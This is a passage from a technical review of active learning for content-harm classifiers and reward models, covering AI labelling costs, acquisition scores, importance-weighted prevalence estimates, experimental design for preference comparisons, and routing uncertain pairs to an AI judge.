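The gain was probably small because a language model had already filtered the pool. About a fifth of the comments in the human-labelled evaluation set were hostile, so 50 random comments already included around ten hostile ones. Filtering had therefore provided most of the benefit that Kirk and colleagues got from active learning. Hakimi and colleagues say their own result may not hold for unfiltered pools.

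AI labels affected the budget more. The costs in the table exclude about $6 for filtering, and the scores are averages over the four base models.

| Training labels | Labelling cost | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 530 human labels, random choice | $44 | 0.691 |
| 530 human labels, chosen by entropy | $44 | 0.707 |
| 3,800 human labels | $316 | 0.732 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | $4 | 0.739 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels | $28 | 0.750 |

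The largest AI-labelled set beat the 3,800 human labels on three base models and lost on the fourth. This result depended on asking GPT-5.2 separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Combining the two questions gave worse training labels at the smaller size.

A developer who can get labels this cheaply has little reason to have people label ordinary training examples. But the AI labels contained errors that are hard to find. On comments about border control, four variants of AI labelling marked comments as hostile 45 to 63 percentage points more often than people did. There were too few of these comments to affect the overall scores much.

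Classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident when wrong than those trained on human labels. With human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 0.90. The range was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2 labels and 21% to 39% with labels from the open model Qwen3.5. Sending low-confidence predictions to reviewers would therefore catch fewer of the errors made by classifiers trained on AI labels.

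Having people review only the conversations on which AI labellers disagree can miss such errors too. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had three AI models from different companies label 32,460 conversations. They accepted the 20,133 labels on which all three models agreed and sent the other 12,327 conversations to people. This reduced human work by 62%. However, a mistake like the one about border control, which every AI variant made, would pass without review unless people also checked a sample of the agreements.

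### When the first labels miss a kind of harm

Active learning needs a few harmful examples to start, and when harm is rare, a developer has to find them by keyword search or a similar method. This search finds some kinds of harm more readily than others. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether active learning later finds the kinds that the search missed.

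The target was hate speech about religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a set of social media comments. Each run started with 50 hateful comments and 50 others, then added 100 labels in each of ten rounds. The starting hateful comments covered all the religious groups in one version and only Muslims in the other, where active learning had to find hate speech about the remaining groups. The table shows averages over 25 runs for random choice and five of the eight methods tested.

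| Method | F1, all groups at the start | F1, only Muslims at the start | Recall, missing groups | Recall, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| BALD | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Core-set | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| BADGE | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Discriminative active learning | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

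Uncertainty sampling did worse than random choice even when the starting labels covered every group. In the biased version, it selected 69 hateful comments, several times as many as random choice would find, but the final classifier recognised only 2% of the hate speech about the missing groups. The number of harmful examples a method finds is therefore a poor measure of how useful its labels are, which is another reason to be cautious about the ratios in OpenAI's experiment.

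Silcock and Löwe's explanation is that a classifier trained on hate speech about Muslims confidently labels hate speech about other groups as harmless, so uncertainty sampling rarely selects it. BADGE has the same weakness.

Some influence scores can also give low priority to hateful comments that the model confidently rates as harmless. If a hateful comment has a predicted chance of harm of 0.01, the factor p(1 − p) in its average squared influence is about 25 times smaller than for a comment at 0.5. When the score measures a comment's influence on its own logit, the comment at 0.01 would need about five times as much leverage to get the same score.

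Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones by their features, without using the harm classifier's predictions. It then selects the comments that the second classifier most confidently identifies as unlabelled. Of the 101 hateful comments it selected, 94 were about the missing groups. This gives some reason to think leverage could find such comments too, since leverage can be high for an input unlike the labelled data even when the harm classifier's prediction is confident. But the core-set method also looks for unfamiliar inputs without using the predictions, and it did no better than random choice on the missing groups. Silcock and Löwe could not explain the difference, so leverage would need to be tested separately.

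The choice of method mattered less on an easier task. When the target was news about world affairs or sport, and the starting set had no sports articles, every targeted method found 86% to 91% of the sports articles in the test set, versus 56% for random selection. The classifier could already separate news topics well, so a few labelled sports articles were enough. On hate speech, precision stayed below 0.2 for every method, so more than four in five of the flagged comments were not in the target class.

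Because early uncertainty scores are unreliable, Oghaz and Garibay (2022), in *Dominant Set-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, first choose atypical texts from clusters of the pool. They give the model's uncertainty more weight only as labels accumulate.

### Uneven coverage of groups

Targeted choice can concentrate on one group even when the pool contains many. *D-CALM* (Hassan and Alikhani, 2023) trained classifiers to identify which group a hateful text attacked. After one round, uncertainty sampling had selected on average more than 25 texts about Jews but fewer than five about people of colour. Random choice was less skewed but still found few examples for the smallest groups.

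Their own method divides the pool into clusters and estimates the classifier's accuracy in each from a labelled development set. It then allocates the next batch in proportion to the error rates. With 50 labels and two clusters in which the classifier is 90% and 60% accurate, the clusters get 10 and 40 labels. Across eight text datasets, this method beat random choice in 33 of 40 comparisons and uncertainty sampling in 32. It also selected roughly twice as many texts about people of colour for labelling as uncertainty sampling did. However, the development set for the hate-speech task had 500 labelled texts, while the classifiers trained on 100 to 300. Those 500 labels have to be counted against any labels saved, as does the validation set for influence.

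Correcting some errors about identity groups requires deliberately written examples. An early version of OpenAI's classifier confidently marked the phrase "black women." as hateful, so uncertainty sampling would have skipped it. Markov and colleagues built 69,000 examples from templates that attached the same insults to identity groups and to objects such as a black blanket. Adding them raised average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

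These experiments group texts by whom they attack, but errors can also depend on who writes them. Only about 5% of the OpenAI training examples were in languages other than English, and Markov and colleagues had not yet rigorously tested the classifier on those languages. Errors in a language that few users write barely change the overall error rate, so a developer has to measure errors separately for each group of speakers and decide how many labels each group should get.

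### Harms that are not in the pool

No acquisition score can select a message that is not in the pool. If developers build the pool from user reports or from messages that the current classifier flags, a new kind of harm may never enter it. Filtering by topic carries the same risk. Hakimi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check 500 of the comments their filter had excluded, and it found no reference to immigration in any of them. Even if GPT-5.2 made no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the share of excluded comments that are relevant is about 0.6%, or some 1,500 of the roughly 252,000 excluded.

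When no examples exist, developers can write or generate them. Markov and colleagues started the training data for some categories, including self-harm, with texts that GPT-3 generated from templates. Later they generated more examples for subcategories that were still rare after several rounds of active learning, and had people label those examples. But the classifier got worse when they trained it on twice as much automatically labelled synthetic data as real data.

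A classifier can also fail on unfamiliar sources while its accuracy looks acceptable. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier on seven datasets and tested it on two others. Its F1 for unsafe conversations fell from 91 on familiar sources to 37 on the new ones, while its accuracy fell only from 89% to 81%.

### When the policy changes

A new rule can make old labels wrong. Krause and Chang note that in the worst case developers must retrain on a completely new dataset, which is one reason they value methods that need only a few hundred labels.

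Support scores do not detect outdated labels. Suppose a policy change makes every type-A message in the toy classifier harmful. Of its 100 labels, 50 still mark such messages as harmless. The leverage of a type-A message is still 0.04, so the prediction looks well supported. Ten new harmful labels would raise the predicted chance of harm only from 50% to 55%, because the model would still be trained on the outdated labels. Correcting those 50 labels would fix the prediction without any new messages.

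Developers should therefore record which rule each label depends on, and correct or remove the affected labels before computing influence or leverage. If they remove all 100, type A has no labels and correctly rises to the top of a leverage ranking. AI labelling can help correct labels. At the price Hakimi and colleagues paid, relabelling their whole pool of 25,974 comments under a new definition would cost $28, and people could focus on checking a sample and deciding difficult cases.

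### When annotators disagree

Hakimi and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed on more than 90% of comments in clear-cut topics but on only 56% to 69% in contested ones. A single extra label on a contested comment therefore adds little information.

Changing the question can help more than adding labels. In a pilot with one combined question, agreement was 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the two separate questions, it was between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale. Most of the remaining disagreement was about whether a comment was negative, not whether it was about immigrants. A domain expert who independently labelled 120 of the comments matched the crowd's majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

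Sometimes the model should learn how annotators disagree. *ACTOR* (2023) gives each annotator a separate output head on a shared network, so the spread between heads can show where people differ. It tests several acquisition scores built from these heads on two hate-speech datasets. Choosing examples by uncertainty about individual annotators worked well on only one.

### Why chosen labels give false rates

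An estimate of the rate of harm from OpenAI's targeted labels would be about twelve times too high. The labels also give a misleading error rate for the classifier, because labelers saw a higher proportion of some kinds of message than users send.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages and blocks the 1,000 that its classifier scores highest. The developer buys labels for 500 blocked messages and 500 unblocked ones, chosen at random within each group. In this example, the sample matches the true rates in each group exactly.

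| | Blocked | Not blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Truly harmful | 400 | 198 | 598 |
| Labels bought | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Harmful labels found | 200 | 1 | 201 |
| Messages each label represents | 2 | 198 | |
| Corrected count of harmful messages | 400 | 198 | 598 |

Without correction, 20.1% of messages appear harmful, and the classifier appears to catch 200 of 201 harmful messages, or 99.5%. The correction weights each labeled message by the number of messages it represents, which is one divided by the chance that the developer selected it. The estimated rate of harm is then 0.6%, and the classifier catches only 400 of 598 harmful messages, or 67%.

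*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, 2008) applied this kind of weighting to active learning. The weighting increases variance, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains. In the example, one label contributes a third of the estimated harm. The 500 unblocked messages would have a 37% chance of including no harmful ones, in which case the classifier would appear to catch everything. If they included two, it would appear to catch only half.

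The weighted design still estimates the rate of harm slightly more precisely than 1,000 purely random labels would, with a standard error of about 0.20 percentage points instead of 0.24. It also yields 201 harmful examples instead of about six.

### Sampling by risk without losing the correction

The correction fails if some messages have no chance of selection. If the developer had spent all 1,000 labels on blocked messages, the sample would contain none of the 198 harmful messages that got through, and no weighting could make up for their absence. Labelling only the messages ranked highest by influence, entropy or any other score has this effect. Silcock and Löwe raise the same problem with keyword searches, because later corrections require every document to have had a known, positive chance of selection.

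Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights for the case where the developer picks inputs one at a time and the probabilities change after every label. If the pool has N inputs, the developer buys M labels, and q is the probability with which the m-th choice was made, the weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

When the pool is much larger than the number of labels, this is close to 1/(Nq).

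There are two ways to give every input a chance of being labeled. The developer can turn the scores into selection probabilities, or usually take the top-ranked input but sometimes pick at random. The second method makes little use of the targeted labels. With 100,000 inputs and a random pick one time in ten, a randomly picked label has a weight of about 10 and a top-ranked label a weight of about 0.00001, so any estimate depends almost entirely on the tenth of labels picked at random.

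Pinterest uses probabilities that rise smoothly with risk. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. It samples each item in proportion to

views^ν × (risk^γ + ε),

where the risk score comes from existing safety models. The constants ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the choice, and the small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. The estimate then divides each item's contribution by its selection probability. Raising γ finds more violations, but beyond a certain point a few large weights dominate the result. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

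An influence or leverage score could replace risk in such a formula. The developer would then get more labels for poorly supported inputs and could still estimate rates from them, provided the system records each input's selection probability when it is selected.

Farquhar and colleagues found that training with the weights can help simple models such as linear regression, in which every example affects the whole fit. In neural networks with many parameters and little data, the weights often made no difference or did harm, and the skew toward informative examples could even improve the model. A developer can therefore train a large classifier on unweighted labels and use the weights only for measurement.

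### The case for a separate random sample

Developers need separate labels to measure a classifier's errors, even if they weight the training labels. A classifier usually does better on examples it has trained on than on new ones, and the weights do not correct for this. The proofs by Farquhar and colleagues do not cover this case because they assume that the model's parameters do not depend on the labels used to estimate its error.

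A random sample of live traffic serves this purpose and needs no weights. It also gives labelers some chance of seeing unfamiliar harms. Markov and colleagues included random samples in every batch so that part of their data would match live traffic. To find out whether selecting by influence works better than selecting by entropy or at random, a developer has to use test examples that none of those methods selected.

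Random samples provide little information about very rare harms. Meta explains that it can estimate only an upper limit on how often people see rare violations. If 10,000 random messages include no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 0.03%, or 300 per million messages. To measure how many rare violations a classifier misses, a developer can set aside a second test sample that favours high-risk messages, then correct the estimate using each message's known probability of being selected.

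Labelling errors also matter more when harm is rare. If labellers recognise a share r of violations and wrongly mark a share f of acceptable content, the measured rate is

rθ + f(1 − θ),

where θ is the true rate. With a true rate of 0.1%, r = 90% and f = 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost double the truth. Subtracting f from the measured rate and dividing by r − f recovers 0.1%, but only if the developer knows both error rates accurately. Pinterest's labels come from an AI model, so Dobi and colleagues estimate r and f by comparing a sample of its decisions with human judgements. They select that sample with the same probabilities as the main one, because errors may be more common on high-risk content. A developer with few human labels to spend may learn more from checking the positives in a random sample than from adding another batch to the training set.

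## Choosing which comparisons to label for reward models

A reward model learns from pairs of responses, and a developer can generate as many pairs as the computing budget allows, whereas the messages available to label for a harm classifier depend on what users send. If thirty language models each answer one prompt, there are 435 possible comparisons, and a person will usually judge only one of them, so it helps to know beforehand how much each comparison would teach the reward model.

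### How much one comparison can teach

The formula that turns two scores into a preference probability is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Because it gives every response a single score, it can't represent a group in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, work out the information in a comparison for a reward model with a linear final layer. Let d be the features of response A minus those of response B, and let θ be the layer's weights, so the score difference is m = θᵀd. As for a harm classifier's logit, the first derivative of the loss with respect to m is p − y, where p is the predicted chance that a person chooses A, and y is 1 if they choose A and 0 if they choose B. Differentiating again gives p(1 − p), and since m = θᵀd, the matrix of second derivatives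 with respect to the weights is

p(1 − p) ddᵀ.

This matrix is the comparison's Fisher information. It doesn't depend on the answer, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) also notes. The matrices for separate comparisons sum to the Hessian of the total loss without a regulariser.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and 0.0099 when one has a 99% chance of winning. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The other factor, ddᵀ, grows with the square of the difference in features. The table multiplies p(1 − p) by the squared length of d for three invented comparisons.

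| Comparison | Length of d | Chance that A wins | Entropy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-copies | 0.1 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.0025 |
| Two different responses, evenly matched | 2 | 50% | 1 bit | 1 |
| Two different responses, clear winner | 2 | 98% | 0.14 bits | 0.078 |

Entropy ranks the near-copies level with the evenly matched pair, but it would take 400 comparisons between near-copies to supply as much information as one comparison of the evenly matched pair. A person choosing between near-copies is about equally likely to pick either one, whatever the correct weights are. If the weights moved by 1 along the direction of d, the predicted chance that A wins would rise from 50% to 52.5% for the near-copies and from 50% to 88% for the evenly matched pair. A few answers could confirm or rule out the larger change, but not the smaller one.

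*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) demonstrates this failure with 100 artificial comparisons. Forty of them had short feature differences and small score differences, and mostly tested the same combination of weights. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on those forty and left other combinations with few labels. It could confidently predict the winner of far fewer comparisons than the other methods could.

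The formula also holds only if people pay attention. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the score difference by an attention factor β and shows that the information in one label about that difference becomes β²p(1 − p). Halving attention quarters the information, so the developer needs four labels to learn as much as from one attentive label. If β is unknown, the developer can't tell from a single comparison whether the preference was weak or the reader was careless. Two long and evenly matched responses are tiring to read, so the comparisons that are most informative according to the formula may lose the most information to inattention.

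### The inverse Hessian in experimental design

Experimental design is the branch of statistics that chooses measurements before anyone takes them. One of its standard rules, D-optimality, maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the volume of the region where the correct weights probably lie. For one further comparison, the determinant becomes

det(H + p(1 − p) ddᵀ) = det(H) × (1 + p(1 − p) dᵀH⁻¹d).

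The term dᵀH⁻¹d is the comparison's leverage, so the best comparison to label next is the one with the highest p(1 − p) times leverage. This product is also the h in the correction for adding a label, so a D-optimal rule picks the comparison whose uncorrected influence estimate overshoots the most.

Influence on a validation loss f, ∇fᵀH⁻¹d, uses the same inverse Hessian but has the gradient of f on one side, so it can rank pairs differently from the D-optimal score. Suppose a reward model has one feature for accuracy and one for rhyme, with diagonal Hessian entries of 4 and 1. One evenly matched pair differs by 1 in accuracy, and another differs by 1 in rhyme. The D-optimal score is 0.0625 for the accuracy pair and 0.25 for the rhyme pair, because the existing labels constrain the rhyme weight less. If the validation loss depends only on accuracy, the rhyme pair has no influence on it, so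 influence ranks the accuracy pair first.

Finding the exact D-optimal batch takes too long because there are too many possible batches. Shen and colleagues instead give each candidate a weight, as influence functions do, start with every candidate included, and compute how fast the determinant would change as each weight changes. They send the candidates with the largest rates to the annotators. This shortcut does not prevent near-duplicates in the batch, because two copies of a pair get the same rate.

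One study compared eight scoring rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two classical design rules, applied to the final layer, performed best and were the most stable. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made labelling more efficient. However, people may find these comparisons harder to judge, and any loss of attention would reduce the gain.

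### Close calls or clear winners

Zhao and Jun object that D-optimality and similar rules account for how uncertain a pair's score difference is, but not for where its plausible values lie relative to zero. If the difference is almost certainly positive, further labels won't change the predicted winner, even if the size of the difference is very uncertain. Their rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the half-width of its confidence interval and selects the pair with the largest result. The table applies it to three invented pairs.

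| Pair | Estimated score difference | Half-width | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The new rule picks Y. Leverage would pick X, whose winner is already clear, and entropy would pick Z, which is nearly established as an even match.

In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based only on interval width. In their example of n unrelated comparisons, all the true score differences are 1 except one, which is a small ε. The number of labels needed grows as n + 1/ε² with their rule and as n/ε² with the width rule. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 versus 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

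On real preferences, reward models trained on comparisons chosen by Zhao and Jun's rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained using five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun also used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. When two other reward models scored these picks, Zhao and Jun's rule did best, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

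In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about close calls. They collected responses from 30 language models to each prompt, and used an ensemble of small heads on a frozen network to estimate each response's score and how uncertain that score was. They then used different methods to choose one pair of responses per prompt, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset, once as a reward model and once as a chatbot. The table shows the gains over the model before this training. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for chatbots as noise.

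| How the pair was chosen | Reward model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain preference | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Two responses that may be the best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Always the same small and large model | +0.100 | +0.137 |

Choosing the pair of answers with the most uncertain preference improved the reward model by 0.019 more than choosing at random, a difference just within the noise. Choosing the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality did clearly better. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a less noisy signal from answers that clearly differ in quality than from two similarly strong ones.

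This doesn't refute the Fisher information formula. Their best rule adds uncertainty to the predicted gap, so a pair can rank highly because the heads' estimate of its gap is uncertain. Responses that differ greatly in quality also tend to differ in their features, which makes ddᵀ large. And p is only the current model's estimate. The formula treats p as correct, so it doesn't account for the strong correction a label produces when the model is confident and wrong.

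Zhao and Jun also had a different aim. They wanted to identify the better response in every pair, even when the two were almost equally good. Mistakes on such pairs do little harm when the reward model is used to train a chatbot, because either response would do. A developer should probably use few labels on near-ties and more on pairs where the reward model could be wrong by a wide margin.

### Label savings, and who supplied the labels

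Two more studies tested active learning on other kinds of reward model. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution instead of the final answer. They used several heads on one network to estimate uncertainty, an approach they took partly from Gleave and Irving (2022). Zhou and Biyik trained small networks to score the movements of simulated robots.

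| Study | Source of the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Jun | Stored human preferences from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset | More accurate than five baselines with the same number of labels |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model that rated each response | Reward model: about 40,000 chosen pairs matched the full set without active selection. Chatbot: 5,000 to 10,000 beat 60,000 random pairs |
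| Duan and colleagues | The reasoning model QwQ-32B | Half the labels matched training on all 100,000 solutions |
| Zhou and Biyik | Simulated choices based on known rewards | With 60 labels per task, as good as or better than four other methods |

In these main experiments, people never judged comparisons that an algorithm had just chosen. Stored labels give one fixed answer per pair, so Zhao and Jun could not ask a second person about a close call, as their theory assumes they can. AI judges and simulated annotators don't get tired. The savings could be smaller with people, for the reasons about attention given above.

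Duan and colleagues report the clearest reduction in labelling. Their system checked each solution's steps up to the first predicted mistake, and sent the solution for labelling if the heads' average confidence in any of those steps fell below 95% or their predictions varied by more than a small threshold. With half the labels, it scored 3.3 percentage points higher than random choice. Using both criteria worked better than using either alone. They searched for the best thresholds on the same benchmark they report, which inflates the result, but most of the other settings also beat random choice. A good label can settle an uncertain case in mathematics because a step is usually right or wrong, but this is less often true of preferences.

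Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a covariance for the reward model and updates it after each answer. To keep the computation manageable, it varies only 200 combinations of the network's parameters. The covariance serves as the inverse Hessian, and the method trains about five times as fast as an ensemble.

Zhou and Biyik selected comparisons by information gain, also known as BALD. It was the only acquisition score that did at least as well as random selection for all five methods; ensemble disagreement and entropy did not. When they replaced the simulated annotator's labels with crowdsourced ones, none of the methods predicted preferences well, which they attribute to differences between the annotators. They also say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models as large as LLMs.

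None of these studies ranked new comparisons by their estimated influence on a validation set. The closest match by title is *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 conference paper that *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) cites. The evidence from experimental design is relevant because experimental design and influence estimation both use the inverse Hessian, but it is indirect because D-optimality does not use a validation set. It is also mixed, since Zhao and Jun's method beat a baseline that selects the pair with the highest leverage.

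### The choice of starting model

Much of the difference between methods may come from the network they are built on. *RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty: small heads on a frozen network, several LoRA adapters, dropout, and a single linear head with a Laplace approximation, whose uncertainty is the square root of leverage. It used three existing preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and models with up to 32 billion parameters. It did not include an active-learning loop, so it measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates but not how many labels they would save.

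The linear head scored highest in most settings but scored below the small heads on one dataset. Both methods use a frozen network, and both improved considerably when that network came from a reward model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. When the network came from a general-purpose language model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which also train the network. *RewardUQ* notes that most earlier work had started from general-purpose models.

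Developers may therefore do better to try changing the starting model before changing the acquisition score. However, this makes support harder to measure, because leverage does not account for the 26 million earlier pairs or other pretraining.

The linear head in *RewardUQ* also omits the factor p(1 − p) when it sums the Hessian. This factor changes whenever the weights do, so omitting it lets the developer add new comparisons without recomputing the old ones. But a pair with a 99% favourite then counts as much as an evenly matched pair with the same difference in features, even though the even pair carries 25 times the information. Directions in feature space that people have tested only with lopsided pairs will therefore look better supported than they are.

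Disagreement between the scores in an ensemble can also be misleading. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that comparisons never fix the overall level of the scores for a prompt. Suppose one head scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6. Their scores differ by 5 points for each response, but both give a 73% chance that people prefer the first. Measuring disagreement on the difference between the two responses' scores avoids this problem. *RewardUQ* addresses it by adding a penalty that keeps scores centred on zero.

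### When the trained model moves away from the labels

The pool of unlabeled examples for a harm classifier changes as users change, while a reward model changes its own pool. Training pushes the chatbot toward responses that the reward model scores highly, and these may differ from any that people have compared.

Suppose the reward model has one feature for accuracy and one for flattery, with Hessian entries of 25 and 1. Before training, two responses to the same prompt typically differ by 1 in accuracy and 0.1 in flattery. The leverage of that comparison is 1²/25 + 0.1²/1 = 0.05, so the standard deviation of the score difference is about 0.22. Training then raises the chatbot's flattery by 2. If a new response differs from an old one by 2 in flattery and 0.2 in accuracy, the leverage is about 4 and the standard deviation is about 2. The Hessian is unchanged, but it constrains this comparison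 much less because the responses differ mainly in flattery, which has the smaller entry.

A support score from the start of training is therefore out of date by the end, and the developer has to recompute it on what the chatbot currently writes. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) builds this into the active-learning loop by drawing each round's candidate pairs from the latest version of the model instead of a fixed pool. The drawback is that the developer has to generate every candidate before scoring it.

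Pairs drawn only from the latest model can still hide the problem. In the example, two new responses might both be flattering and differ by only 0.1 on that feature. If they also differ by 0.2 in accuracy, the comparison's leverage is 0.01, which looks very safe. But it is still uncertain whether people like the flattery at all, and they can answer that only by comparing a new response with a less flattering one. A developer should therefore keep some responses from earlier versions in the pool.

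Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, show what can happen without new labels. They trained language models on mathematics problems and used the majority answer among a model's own attempts as the label. Performance improved at first, but the majority answers became steadily less accurate, so the model trained on more and more of its own mistakes, and its performance then collapsed. Leaving out the wrong labels kept training stable.

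Wang and colleagues then obtained correct answers for some of the problems. Their acquisition score measures how much the correct label would change the training signal. The score is similar to influence but doesn't require a Hessian. If five of eight attempts give one answer and three give another, the score is zero when the majority is right, because the label changes nothing. If the three are right, the score is twice what it would be if all eight were wrong, because the label removes the reward for the wrong answer and also adds one for the right answer.

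Computing the score requires the correct answer, so the method trains two small classifiers to predict the score before a problem is labeled, using the model's internal state, the lengths of its attempts and the spread of its answers. With correct answers for 20% of the problems, the method beat training on majority answers alone and came much closer to full supervision. The experiment used problems with checkable answers and labels that came with the datasets, and it involved no reward model. Still, it supports buying labels throughout training, when they would change the next update, rather than all at the start.

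### Sending uncertain pairs to an AI judge or a person

A developer can also use uncertainty to decide who judges a pair while the chatbot is training. Xu and colleagues trained a preference model, which takes both responses at once, on 6,766 pairs. When its uncertainty about a pair exceeded a threshold, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 judged that pair instead. The uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λ × leverage),

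where λ is a constant and the leverage comes from the preference model's last layer. This makes the experiment one of the few direct tests of leverage on preference data. The table shows the percentage of benchmark pairs that the combined system got right.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
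| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Uncertainty was higher on both benchmarks than on the training data, and the preference model made more mistakes when uncertainty was higher. Routing by uncertainty also helped somewhat in training. A chatbot trained with 18.3% of its pairs sent to the judge this way won 29.8% of its matches on a benchmark of hard prompts, compared with 28.5% for random routing at a similar rate and 28.1% for no routing.

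These results are better than those of Shi and colleagues, who found no average benefit from sending an AI's uncertain answers to people. A likely reason is that DeepSeek-R1 was right 20 percentage points more often than the preference model on RM-Bench, so almost any sensible way of choosing which comparisons to send it would have improved accuracy. People are seldom that much more accurate than a strong AI judge.

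The gap also varied by subject. On RM-Bench, the judge was right on 95.7% of mathematics pairs and the preference model on 59.5%, but on safety pairs the figures were 92.0% and 91.2%. On RewardBench, with 42.5% of all pairs sent to the judge, uncertainty-based routing did worse on safety pairs than random routing, getting 90.0% right compared with 91.6%. Either the preference model was confident about many of its safety errors, or the router sent the judge pairs from other subjects instead. Either way, a developer who cares about safety would need to set a separate quota of judge calls for safety pairs.

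Based on these numbers, an AI judge seems the obvious choice for mathematics and code, where it is far more accurate than the reward model and its verdict is easy to check. The judge added little on safety, so human labels are more likely to be worth their price there. A person should also decide when the judge changes its verdict after the two responses swap places, or when the written policy doesn't make clear which response is better. If the reward model was trained on the judge's labels, a second verdict from the judge will tend to repeat the same mistakes, and only a person or an unrelated model can expose them.

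Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators and training the reward model on the answers, but tested neither step. *CoAct* (2026) describes a loop of this kind, which adds a batch of expert-labelled pairs and a batch of AI-labelled pairs to the training set in every round. Once the reward model has trained on the judge's verdicts, leverage falls for all similar pairs, whether the verdicts were right or wrong, and the router will stop flagging them. People should therefore check a random sample of the verdicts before any are added to the training set.

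## Finding old labels that people should check again

A developer can also spend part of a labelling budget on rechecking labels in the existing training set. Influence functions are better suited to this than to choosing new inputs, because the developer can compute each gradient from the existing label instead of guessing a missing one. The ranking of labels to recheck can also be fairly rough, because if a person finds that a label was correct, the developer has only paid for one judgement and the training set is no worse.

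For a harm classifier, the calculation uses the same alignment term as before, ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇η(x). With p as the predicted chance of harm and y as the existing label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the estimated drop in validation loss is

- alignment × (y − p) if the developer removes the label
- alignment × (2y − 1) if the developer reverses it.

The removal and reversal estimates can rank labels differently. Suppose someone wrongly labelled a message harmful, and the alignment is 1. If the model predicts a 60% chance of harm, removing the label lowers the validation loss by an estimated 0.4. If the model has learned the wrong label so well that it predicts 98%, the estimate is only 0.02. The estimate for reversing the label is 1 in both cases. A ranking based on removal can therefore miss wrong labels that the model has memorised, so the reversal estimate seems better for a developer who plans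 to correct labels. The studies below all use the removal estimate or a close variant.

### The procedure

1. Experts label a small validation set of the same kind of input as the training data, and a separate test set.
2. The developer trains the model on all the old labels, estimates each label's influence on the validation loss, and sorts the labels so that the most damaging come first.
3. People judge the examples at the top of the list, mixed with randomly chosen ones, without seeing the old labels.
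4. The developer corrects the labels that reviewers agree are wrong, retrains the model and measures it on the test set.
5. The developer repeats the cycle until the top-ranked labels are wrong no more often than the random ones.

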